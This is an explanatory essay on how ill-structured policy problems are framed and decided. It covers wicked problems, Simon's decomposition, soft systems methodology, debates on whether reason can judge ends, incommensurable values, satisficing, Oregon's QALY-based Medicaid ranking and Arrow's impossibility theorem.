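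Morozov objects that anyone who uses BinCam to reduce waste has already decided that the problem is careless households, which leaves out the companies that choose how much packaging to use. His objection would stand even if BinCam worked perfectly and households recycled more, so it differs from the usual complaint that technological fixes fail or have side effects.

The charge doesn't hold against every cheap fix. People may put up with something for centuries because they can do nothing about it, as they did with failing eyesight before there were spectacles, and a remedy then gives them a good reason to call it a problem. So the fact that a fix came first shows very little. It is more useful to ask which other descriptions of the trouble people dropped once they had the fix, and whether they did so because those descriptions were wrong or because acting on them would have cost more.

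Bacchi, in *Comparing WPR and critical discourse analysis*, describes a way to identify the problem a proposal takes for granted by looking at what it offers to do. The method is called WPR, short for "What's the problem represented to be?" A plan to retrain the unemployed, for example, implies that they lack skills. Identifying this assumption does not show that it is false, since some unemployed people do lack skills.

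### Building up structure piece by piece

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon thought that people exaggerated the difference between these problems and ordinary ones. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what a well-structured problem is supposed to have, including a definite test for any proposed solution, a way to represent every position and move, and calculations short enough to carry out. Simon then argued that even chess falls short of these requirements, because it is well structured during a single move but ill structured over a whole game. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can calculate far enough to be sure of it, so a program picks the move that scores best on a rough formula and repeats the calculation after the opponent replies.

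Simon's main example is an architect asked to design a house, a task that starts with almost no structure. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. The architect then breaks the task down. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs a roof and utilities, and the utilities include heating. For heating, the architect recalls the requirements or looks them up in a handbook, such as keeping the house at 70° when it is −5° outside. The rest is an ordinary engineering problem. If the walls and roof cover 3,000 square feet and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference, the system must supply 3,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 22,500 BTU an hour.

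Organisations do the same thing on a larger scale. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship:

1. The First Sea Lord and his assistant chief of staff say roughly what speed, range, guns and armour they want.
2. The Director of Naval Construction draws up several provisional schemes, with the size and cost of each.
3. The Sea Lords agree on the general lines of the ship.
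4. Specialists join one after another, starting with engines and guns and going on to torpedoes, boats and signals.
5. When their requirements turn out to overlap, they meet and look for the compromises that will harm the ship least.
6. The Board approves the finished design.

Some fourteen departments took part in settling the final details, and each could treat its own part as a fairly definite task.

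Simon acknowledged that dividing a problem into parts has weaknesses. People working on one part tend to neglect its effects on the others, and a late decision can undo an early one without anybody noticing. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who begins with the façade will design a different house from one who begins with the rooms. A good procedure divides the task where the parts affect each other least.

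Critics sometimes say that the real problem solving is over once somebody has given a problem its structure. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if so, a person working through a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring. Their reply also assumes a series of similar puzzles, which Rittel and Webber say planners lack.

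He showed that people can make progress on a problem nobody has fully stated, but working piece by piece helps less when people disagree about what the whole is for. The fourteen departments all wanted the Navy to have a good ship, and a Board had the authority to approve one. But people who live in the path of a proposed road may not want it built, and they are not among the highways department's specialists.

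### Degrees of wickedness

In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Turnbull and Hoppe (2018) reject the idea that wicked problems are a separate class. They regard a problem as a judgement that people make about a situation, and think its difficulty depends mainly on the political distance between those people, for example in their ideas and interests. A problem is very hard when people keep this distance so wide that they cannot agree even on partial answers. Policy workers therefore settle some smaller questions and leave others open until there is enough agreement to act.

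In their later paper, Hoppe and Turnbull attribute difficulty to uncertainty about the facts and disagreement about values, which combine to give four types of problem. In *Position*, written for a machine learning conference, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) uses a similar division to suggest how AI developers should respond to each type. The first and last examples in the table are hers.

| Facts | Values | Example | Suggested response |
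|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Shared | Turning wind turbines to produce the most energy | Standard AI methods |
| Uncertain | Shared | Treating a new disease | Look for plans that hold up under many assumptions |
| Known | Disputed | Deciding whether to allow assisted dying | Map who and what the decision affects, and set out the trade-offs |
| Uncertain | Disputed | Protecting wildlife on land that people use | Do all of this, then monitor the results and be ready to revise |

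A problem can change type. A new disease becomes routine to treat when researchers find a cure, and a routine road scheme can turn into a bitter dispute when residents see the route.

Some evidence supports treating wickedness as a matter of degree. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few problems, if any, as having all the properties of a wicked problem. The survey measured opinions rather than the problems themselves, but it suggests that the full list of properties describes an extreme. According to a research brief from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, which draws on work by John Alford and Brian Head, officials who treat all wicked problems as equally wicked respond to all of them in the same way, and that response is unlikely to suit any particular one.

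The difficult cases also include problems with a large technical component. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) looks at disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, in which scientific knowledge is central. It argues that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies however much scientific information is available, so more information alone is unlikely to resolve it.

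The four types leave out one of Rittel and Webber's best points, that some mistakes are permanent. Two towns may be equally uncertain and equally divided, one about a bus timetable and the other about a dam. The first town can try a timetable and change it in the spring, but the second has to do much more of its arguing before it acts.

### A procedure for people who disagree

Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* uses "problem structuring" to mean systematic procedures that help people structure and solve ill-defined problems. One of the best known is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University developed from the late 1960s onwards. They had tried to use systems engineering in organisations and found that it required a clear objective, which managers often could not give them.

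Suppose a town library is losing visitors and the council wants to know what to do. A study in Checkland's style might go as follows:

1. The group talks to staff, visitors and people who have stopped coming, and draws a large informal picture of what happens in the library and who is unhappy about it.
2. It writes several short definitions of what the library might be for. One describes a system for lending books, another a warm place to sit for people who have nowhere else to go, and a third a service that helps people fill in government forms online.
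3. For each definition, it lists the activities that such a library would have to carry out.
4. It compares each list with what the library does now. The lending list may show nothing missing, while the list for online forms shows that nobody on the staff has the time to help.
5. It looks for changes that make sense in the light of the comparison and that the people involved could accept.
6. The library makes those changes, and the group looks at the situation again.

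The definitions are deliberately one-sided. The group considers what would follow if the library were really a warm place to sit, but nobody has to agree that it is. Checkland did not expect the group to reach consensus, but somebody who cares about books and somebody who cares about the homeless might both accept longer opening hours, for different reasons.

The evidence for the method is fairly weak. It consists mainly of case studies, many of them by people who ran the exercise themselves and had reason to think well of it. Success is also hard to define, because the method is meant for situations in which people disagree about what would count as success. A fairer test could randomly assign similar libraries to this method or to an ordinary series of meetings, then ask people to judge the resulting plans without knowing how each was produced.

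Structured procedures can also narrow people's thinking. *Research and Design Practice* (Ullmark, 2011) describes designers after the Second World War who borrowed scientific techniques to get from specified goals to optimal solutions. Studies found that people who used these methods paid more attention to timelines than to new ideas and left wider social questions aside. Checkland's method should be less prone to this fault because people using it have to question the goal, but a tired committee can still follow its steps mechanically.

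No procedure can make a powerful participant listen, either. Hoppe and Turnbull stress that people use power as well as thought to settle what a problem is. If the council has already decided to sell the building, the group may produce excellent definitions of the problem without changing anything.

### How a wrongly set problem shows itself

A plan can meet its objective and still do harm outside the problem as it was defined. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that autonomous driving reduces a vehicle's operational emissions by 21% on average. Engineers who set out only to reduce the vehicle's emissions have succeeded. But easier car travel may lead people to travel more by car, and she reports estimates of the increase ranging from 2% to 47%. If the saving applies to each mile, a rise in travel of about 27% would cancel it (0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1). Autonomous cars could therefore reduce or raise total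 emissions from driving, and engineers can't tell which by studying only the vehicle.

Another sign is the way analysts explain their failures. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön noticed that they used "junk categories", blaming "politics" or "personality" when people rejected their recommendations. Members of the helping professions wrote off a person who resisted help as a "problem tenant" or a "rebellious child". Designers of information systems for managers could avoid noticing that staff had begun to play games with the system. In each case, professionals could keep their description of the problem by dismissing or ignoring evidence against it.

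Politics does sometimes block a good plan, though, and people who resist can be mistaken, as some parents are about vaccines. Planners can make more progress by asking objectors what they think the problem is. Residents who oppose a new road may be worried that their houses will lose value, and the planners can estimate that loss and add it to the costs. Or they may say that their children will have to cross the road to get to school, and the planners may then need to reconsider where it should go and whether to build it.

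## Deciding what to aim for

If the planners agree with the parents that the problem is children's safety on the way to school, they still have to decide how much safety to aim for and how much weight to give other things, such as quick journeys to work. An engineer can tell them what a footbridge would cost and how many injuries it would probably prevent. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can work out what to want by any kind of reasoning. If people can reason only about means, then technical rationality is practical reason at its best, and their final goals must come from somewhere else, such as feeling or upbringing.

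### Whether reason can judge ends

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the classic argument that we cannot judge ends by reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that we use reason to discover what is true or false. It can correct a belief, because a belief describes the world and may be wrong. A desire does not describe the world, so it cannot be false, and reason cannot correct it.

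Reason can still correct a desire that rests on a mistake. Someone who wants to move to a village because it is quiet may change their mind when they learn that there is a noisy quarry nearby. Hume's argument concerns the desires that remain once a person has corrected all such mistakes. He accepted the odd consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

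In his lecture "Science as a Vocation", Max Weber said that science can tell people which means will achieve an end, what else those means will bring about and whether their aims conflict, but not which aim to choose. Such information can help a good deal, as when a council that wants a faster road past the school loses interest after learning that drivers would save 40 seconds. Many public arguments about goals are about means to some further goal, and facts can change people's minds about those means. But Weber thought science could not judge between two people who understand all the consequences and still want different things.

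In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) protested against this whole way of thinking. He helped found the Frankfurt School of German social theorists, and he called instrumental rationality "subjective reason". He contrasted it with the "objective reason" of Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, who thought the world has a rational order and judged a life by how well it fits that order. On the subjective view, people can compare two aims only as means to a third, so calling justice better than oppression sounds as meaningless as calling an egg better than milk.

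Horkheimer was most worried about politics. He argued that if powerful economic groups expect to gain by setting up a dictatorship and have a real chance of success, subjective reason gives no grounds for objecting, and by its standard they would be foolish not to try. He noted that Bertrand Russell denied that ethical judgements can be true but still insisted on seeing horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer admired Russell for this but called it inconsistent.

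Horkheimer describes what people lose if Hume is right, but that loss is not a reason to think Hume was wrong. The older philosophers also disagreed about what the rational order required, and Aristotle thought it included slavery. On Hume's view, people can't accuse a dictator of a mistake in reasoning, though the accusation probably wouldn't stop him. They can still oppose him because they hate cruelty, and join with others who hate it too.

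The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard questions whether Hume's followers can keep even the part of practical reason that they accept. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why anyone is required to take the means to their ends. For example, a man might say he wants to keep his teeth but never go to the dentist.

1. If his end is simply whatever he wants most, his behaviour shows that he wants to avoid the dentist more than he wants to keep his teeth. He has therefore taken the right means to his real end.
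2. The same reasoning would excuse anything that anybody did. Nobody could ever break the rule about taking the means, and a rule that nobody can break cannot guide anyone.
3. To say that he has gone wrong, we have to say that keeping his teeth still has a claim on him when his fear of the drill is stronger.
4. That is a judgement about what he ought to pursue, and goes beyond a report of what he desires.

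So the duty to take the means to an end presupposes reasons for having that end. Korsgaard concludes that the rule about means cannot coherently be accepted as the only requirement of practical reason.

One way to resist is to give up the rule. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay argues that in a satisfactory version, it must be reasonable to expect people to follow the rule and possible for them to break it. He finds versions that meet each requirement, but none that meets both.

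People can also treat an end as worthwhile when it isn't. A burglar who leaves his crowbar at home has bungled the job, although nobody thinks he ought to be burgling. His case suggests only that people who adopt an end must regard it as worth pursuing. So if a technical adviser tells a council that it "should" build a bypass because that is the cheapest way to shorten journeys, she is relying on somebody's judgement that shorter journeys are worth having.

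A few philosophers go further than Korsgaard. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out that the 8.15 train reaches Leeds by ten is just reasoning about trains, since someone with no wish to go to Leeds could do it equally well.

### Making an end more specific

This leaves open how a council should reason about its aims. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their ends rationally, in large part by making vague ends more specific.

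Suppose the council wants safe streets. It could take this to mean as few road injuries as possible, or that an eight-year-old can walk to school without an adult. These are two views of what safe streets would be, not means of achieving them. The council also wants children to get some exercise. Persuading parents to drive their children everywhere could reduce injuries, but the children would walk less. Letting children walk alone therefore fits better with the council's other aims, which is a reason to adopt it as the aim. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation, gives a general test, which is that people should specify an end so that it fits best with all their other ends. It adds that trained perception helps them notice which ends a situation involves.

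People can also reason their way to giving up an end. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, describes someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more they see of medicine. The example is a reply to the objection that deliberation has to start from ends and so cannot be about them. The would-be doctor started from an end, but looking into the means gave them a reason to change it.

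The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a harder objection, that people cannot choose rationally between ends without a common measure for them. Richardson answers that Sidgwick wrongly expected the most authoritative judgements to be the most general ones. Many of our firmest judgements are concrete. A parent can be surer that a toddler shouldn't play beside a main road than of any theory of welfare, and can use that judgement to test the theory. Richardson also thinks that the person deliberating decides where justification stops, which need not be at an ultimate end.

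Garver finds all this convincing, but he points out that Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill had a practical motive for keeping ends out of the argument. They wanted people to be free to live in different ways without having to defend their choices in public. Their concern is fair if the people asking for a defence are officials with power over those choices.

Ends can also fit together without being good, as they do for a miser who cares only about money. A follower of Hume could accept all of Richardson's examples and add that the reasoning always began with something the person already cared about. I would not expect Richardson's method to change what the miser cares about, but most people care about many things and have plenty to reason from.

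If he is right that the council only finds out what it means by safe streets when it looks at footbridges and speed limits, an analyst who insists on a final objective at the first meeting will get a worse one than an analyst who waits.

### Two careers and a small improvement

Sometimes a person has two good ends that conflict however they are specified. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out an argument that two such careers need not be equally good just because neither is better, so the person can't assume they may as well toss a coin. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. In what follows, A is the legal career, B is the musical career, and A+ is the same legal career with a slightly higher salary.

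1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B. A small pay rise does not settle whether to give up music.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

One reply is that one career is better and the person doesn't know which, since people choosing careers are ignorant of a great deal. Chang answers in *Hard Choices* with a case in which ignorance is much less plausible. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and finds neither tastier. They add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, and still find neither tastier. No expert knows better than they do which dessert tastes better to them. If the pattern can arise there, it may also arise with careers, even for a person who knew everything about both.

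This causes trouble for optimisation because of completeness, the assumption that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. If neither career is better, completeness makes them equally good, and by step 4 the career with the pay rise must then be better than the other. Anyone who accepts the first three steps therefore has to give up either completeness or the assumption that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

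Utility functions have completeness built into them. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Suppose the clarinet gets 70. Neither career is better, so law must also get 70. Law with a pay rise must get more, say 70.1, which ranks it above the clarinet. Using smaller decimals doesn't help, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, concludes that it is unclear how standard utility functions could represent rational preferences of this kind.

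### Three explanations of the hard choice

Raz thought that the two careers cannot be compared. He called them incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Other writers use the word to mean only that two things lack a common unit, which need not make it hard to choose between them. A lifetime's achievement is clearly worth more than a slice of pie, even though no unit measures both.

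Raz also thought that a person can choose rationally between incommensurable options, those that cannot be compared. If a pear and a banana are incommensurable and you want the pear, that desire makes it rational to take it. Chang objects that if the desire was relevant, it should have counted in the first comparison, which would then have favoured the pear, and using it again afterwards counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in later creates a different choice. Raz's defenders might reply that some considerations should count only when the others fail to settle the choice, as penalties decide a cup match only after a draw.

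Chang herself thinks the careers do compare, but in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". A teacher might give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a solid but unoriginal one. The essays are in the same neighbourhood of quality without being exactly equal. Chang argues that such things can be compared by asking whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If one small step along the line cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he is comparable with Michelangelo too.

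Arguments that proceed by small steps need care, because removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, thinks vagueness also explains the hard choices. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs more carefully would not settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than the clarinet, worse or equally good.

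Broome's main argument also uses the pay rise. A big enough rise would make law better, but it is hard to believe that there is an exact pound at which this happens. Suppose that for smaller rises it is plainly false that either career is better. For some slightly larger rise, it will be false that the clarinet is better but unclear whether law is. Broome holds that if it is false that the clarinet is better, and not false that law is better, then it must be true that law is better. That principle turns the unclear cases into cases where law is better, so there would be an exact pound after all. He therefore concludes that the smaller rises are also vague cases, rather than cases where it is plainly false that either career is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to his principle, which weaken the argument.

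Chang replies that vagueness would make these choices too easy. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can call him bald or not as we like, and no substantive question remains. But when people settle a hard choice arbitrarily, Chang argues, how the options compare remains an open question. I find this suggestive but not decisive, because people also keep wondering about important choices for other reasons, such as regret.

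The three views lead to different advice. On Broome's view, a person may have to settle a vague matter by deciding it, and on Raz's, they can follow what they want. Chang says that they can commit themselves to something about one career, such as its financial security, and so create a new reason for choosing it. They can also drift into a career because it pleases their parents. If she is right about commitment, part of the reason for the choice comes into existence when the person makes it, so an analyst could not have included it in the objective beforehand.

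### Using several utility functions

A decision theorist can accept that no single utility function represents the person's values and use several together. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a similar line, treating an unresolved conflict as one in which more than one ranking is admissible. Suppose the person scores each job out of ten for money and for satisfaction. They can't say exactly how much weight money should get, but they are sure that it is between 40% and 60%, with satisfaction getting the rest. The scores here are invented:

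| Job | Money | Satisfaction | Total if money gets 40% | Total if money gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Law with a pay rise | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Office job | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

One job counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every admissible weight. Law with a pay rise is then better than law without one, but neither is better or worse than the clarinet. A single function could not produce this pattern. The method also lets the person discard the office job, which scores lower than all the others at every weight.

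Giving each job a range of scores on one scale would not work as well as using several utility functions. Law might score 60 to 70, and law with a pay rise 61 to 71. If law is not better than the clarinet because their ranges overlap, then law with a pay rise is not better than law either, because those ranges also overlap. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that ranges of this kind cannot represent options on a par. Several utility functions avoid the problem in the example because each one applies the same weight to both versions of law.

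The method still doesn't choose between the clarinet and law at the higher salary. The person could average the admissible weights, which gives money a weight of 50%. But at that weight the clarinet and law at the original salary both score 6.5, so the pay rise makes law the better choice, which the person denied. They could instead pick the job whose lowest total across the admissible weights is highest, which again favours law. That rule is cautious, and somebody would have to decide to be cautious.

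It is safe to discard an option only if another is better in one respect and at least as good in every other. Requiring the other option to be merely "not worse" in the remaining respects is too weak, because options on a par are also not worse than each other. Hedden examines the corresponding rule for what is better for different people and shows that it can produce a cycle, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

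Programmable Mutter quotes Ben Recht as saying that "we can't optimize a trade-off." He is right about the final choice, but analysts can do a lot beforehand by removing bad options and showing what people would have to give up for each good one.

### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed another way of choosing, which he called satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A person sets a good-enough level for each criterion, looks through the options as they turn up, and takes the first that reaches every level. They can raise the levels if good options are plentiful, or lower them if no option meets them.

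Someone who wants a job that scores at least 4 for money and 5 for satisfaction would reject the office job and accept any of the others. They don't have to decide how much satisfaction a given amount of money is worth. They take the first acceptable offer, so they would become a clarinettist if an orchestra made an offer first.

Simon's original concern was that people lack the knowledge and computing power to find the best option, even where their values do not conflict. Economists sometimes answer that a satisficer is really optimising, once the time, effort and money that further search would take are counted. But a person cannot calculate the best time to stop without knowing how good the undiscovered options are likely to be, and finding that out requires another search.

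Satisficing has weaknesses too. The result depends on the order in which options appear, and someone has to choose the acceptable levels, which is a value judgement. A person could also accept a law job at the lower salary when the same job at the higher salary was listed on the next page. They can avoid that mistake by checking whether another known option is at least as good on every count and better on at least one.

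Simon later applied the idea to cities. In a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial* reproduced in Programmable Mutter, he wrote that designers of cities, buildings and economies must "give up the aim of creating systems that will optimize some hypothesized utility function". Two architects may produce different plans that both meet the requirements, and Simon thought it might be a mistake to ask which is better. Variety may be worth having in itself, partly because it lets people value the search as well as the result. He suggested treating city planning as a creative activity that many residents could join, instead of a service planners perform for them.

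This advice suits a city's parks and high streets much better than its sewers. Few residents would want to help design the sewers, and engineers who choose the cheapest pump that does the job are not suppressing anybody's way of life. But people may reasonably want different things from a park or a high street, and may enjoy helping to design it.

In Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell gives the example of a trade-off between spending public money on a playground and spending it on a fire station. A town council could require that a fire engine can reach every house within ten minutes and that every child lives within half a mile of a playground. If the budget covers both, the council doesn't have to decide how much fire protection a playground is worth. If it doesn't, the council has to lower one of the standards, and parents and shopkeepers may disagree about which.

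## Combining the values of many people

Parents and shopkeepers may each know exactly what they want from their council, but the council has one budget and has to act for all of them. Its choice can be treated as an optimisation problem only if someone combines everyone's interests into a single number. Economists usually measure those interests in money, and health planners often measure them in years of good health.

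### Adding up money and years of health

Cost-benefit analysis combines people's values by measuring them in money. Analysts estimate how much the people who gain from a project would pay to have it and how much the people who lose would pay to stop it. They recommend the project if the first total is larger.

Suppose a council is thinking of closing a street near a school to through traffic. The 200 families nearby would each pay up to $300 for the safer walk, a total of $60,000. The 1,000 drivers who use the street would each pay up to $80 to keep their short cut, a total of $80,000. An analyst would advise the council to leave the street open.

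The usual argument for this advice is that the drivers could pay the families $70,000 to put up with the traffic. Both groups would then be $10,000 better off than if the council closed the street. But analysts require only that the drivers could pay, and if the drivers don't, the families lose.

The analyst's advice also depends on incomes. If the families were richer and would pay $600 each, their total would be $120,000 and the analyst would recommend closing the street, even though the street would be no more dangerous than before. Analysts can give extra weight to a poor family's dollar, but somebody has to choose the weight.

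Health planners avoid this problem by using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year of illness or disability usually counts as something in between. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, reports that the state of Oregon valued a year with chronic pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness at 0.747. Ending such pain for 20 years is therefore worth 20 × (1 − 0.747) ≈ 5.1 QALYs, slightly more than giving somebody else five extra years of perfect health. A rich person's QALY counts the same as a poor person's, but many people would hesitate to rank relieving one person's pain above extending another person's life.

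### Oregon's ranking of treatments

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Baker describes how Medicaid then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. After a public outcry, officials wanted a more defensible way to decide what to cover. The state planned to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and limit the cost by covering fewer treatments. A new Health Services Commission would rank the treatments, and legislators would fund them from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

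Baker and the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) explain the method that the Commission tried first:

1. Health professionals estimated how likely each outcome was, with and without treatment, five years after the illness began.
2. In a telephone survey, 1,001 people scored symptoms and impairments from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health).
3. Staff used these scores to calculate the average benefit of each treatment, and multiplied it by the number of years the benefit would last.
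4. They divided the cost of the treatment by this total and ranked the treatments, with the lowest cost per unit of benefit at the top.

David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the Commission, published some of the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. Two of them became notorious:

| Treatment | Cost | Benefit | Years | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
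| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 38 ÷ (0.08 × 4) ≈ $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 4,015 ÷ (0.71 × 48) ≈ $118 |

In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo grows outside the womb, and the woman can bleed to death. Surgery for this condition ranked next to dental caps because the state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and the small benefits of 105 caps add up to almost as much as the benefit of the surgery. Surgery for appendicitis also ranked near dental caps. The Commission withdrew the draft list after widespread criticism.

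### Why the ranking looked wrong

Some experts thought the public had misread the list. Hans and Hall's *The Oregon Plan*, an article from the early 1990s, explains that a high rank means a treatment produces more health per dollar, not that it saves more lives than those below it. The physician David Eddy, whose defence of the method Baker summarises, added that people don't need a cost-effectiveness analysis if they already know what is important.

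Eddy's point would be stronger if the numbers had been sound. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found a correlation of −0.08, or practically no relationship. The revised list of 1991 had a correlation of 0.39, even though the Commission had stopped ranking by cost-effectiveness. So the public may have rejected a list that was a poor guide even to value for money.

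The survey scores were one possible source of error. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, cite a study that asked people to imagine a pea-sized cyst on one hand that hurt mildly about once a month. They gave it an average score of 92 out of 100. Taken literally, this means that curing 12 or 13 such cysts does as much good as preventing a death. People seem to exaggerate minor troubles on a scale like this. The cyst's eight-point loss equals the benefit of 0.08 that Oregon assigned to capping a tooth. If the true benefit of a cap were 0.02, a unit of benefit would cost $475, and capping would drop far below the operation on the list.

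Hadorn believed that better numbers would not have saved the list. He appealed to the "rule of rescue", a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986 for the feeling that we must save people in immediate danger of death. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes Jonsen's worry that this can become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". The money spent on a rescue would otherwise have helped other patients, who are just as real although nobody knows their names.

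British officials have encountered the same feeling. According to *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, the public repeatedly opposed decisions by NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. In 2009 NICE relaxed its cost limit for treatments that extend the lives of patients who do not have long to live.

Baron and Ubel tested another explanation, that people looking at a finished list notice the benefits and neglect the costs. In their first experiment, 70 people rated 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then saw a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven of them wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up, so neglect of cost probably explains a small part of the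 reaction in Oregon.

Many people would object to the ranking even if they kept the costs in mind and trusted every figure. They think 105 capped teeth matter less than one woman's life, however the benefits add up. An analyst can try to respect this by asking people how many treated toothaches would matter as much as one life saved, and using the answers as weights. But somebody who says that no number would be enough rejects adding these benefits together, and no weight above zero can represent that view.

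### How the Commission changed the list

For its second attempt, the Commission sorted treatments into 17 categories. Its eleven members scored each category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and how essential it was to basic health care. Staff weighted and averaged the scores. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or no good came last.

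Within most categories, staff ranked treatments by benefit, without dividing by cost. The commissioners then moved items by hand if their positions seemed unreasonable, and here they considered cost again. They reported a list of 709 items to the legislature in 1991.

The ranking still depended heavily on case-by-case judgement. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that commissioners adjusted more than 70% of items by hand under the old method, and fewer than 5% under the formula the state adopted in 2008. The new formula evidently matches the commissioners' judgement much better, though that doesn't show that their judgement is right.

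Ranking whole categories of treatment also has odd consequences. Hans and Hall point out that if legislators follow such a list strictly, everyone eligible for heart surgery must have it before anyone gets a new hip. Yet the last few heart operations may barely help the patients who get them, while the first few hip replacements would let people walk again. Economists would look for the mix of operations that does the most good.

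In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because it might discriminate against disabled people. Treatments that saved a life without full recovery ranked below those that restored full health, and the scores for impairments came from the general public, who may think worse of life in a wheelchair than wheelchair users do. Oregon revised the plan and won approval in March 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. The argument over disability went on for decades, and in 2024 *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, testimony to the state legislature, backed a bill to keep QALYs out of the ranking.

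Oregon is the only American state with such a list. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that federal regulators will not let the state decide coverage by a treatment's rank after 1 January 2027.

### Rankings that no rule can combine

Oregon's commissioners gave scores out of ten, but voters often say only which option they prefer. The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible ranking for society, and published his answer in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Suppose three councillors rank a clinic, a bus service and a park:

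| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Bus | Park |
| Ben | Bus | Park | Clinic |
| Cara | Park | Clinic | Bus |

Ana and Cara prefer the clinic to the bus, Ana and Ben prefer the bus to the park, and Ben and Cara prefer the park to the clinic, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

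The Marquis de Condorcet had described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It gives society a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
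- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

The proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. A group is decisive if society must prefer one option to another whenever everyone in the group does.

1. Everybody together is a decisive group, by the condition about unanimous preferences.
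2. Take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Let everyone in the first part rank the options as Ana does, everyone in the second part as Ben does, and anyone outside the group as Cara does.
3. Both parts prefer the bus to the park, so society must too.
4. If society prefers the clinic to the park, it has followed the first part against everybody else. If it doesn't, the park is at least as good as the clinic. The bus is better than the park, so it is also better than the clinic, and society has followed the second part against everybody else.
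5. One of the two parts has therefore got its way on a pair of options while everyone else disagreed. Since only people's views on that pair count, it will always get its way there, and a short further argument extends this to every pair. That part is a smaller decisive group.
6. Repeating the division eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

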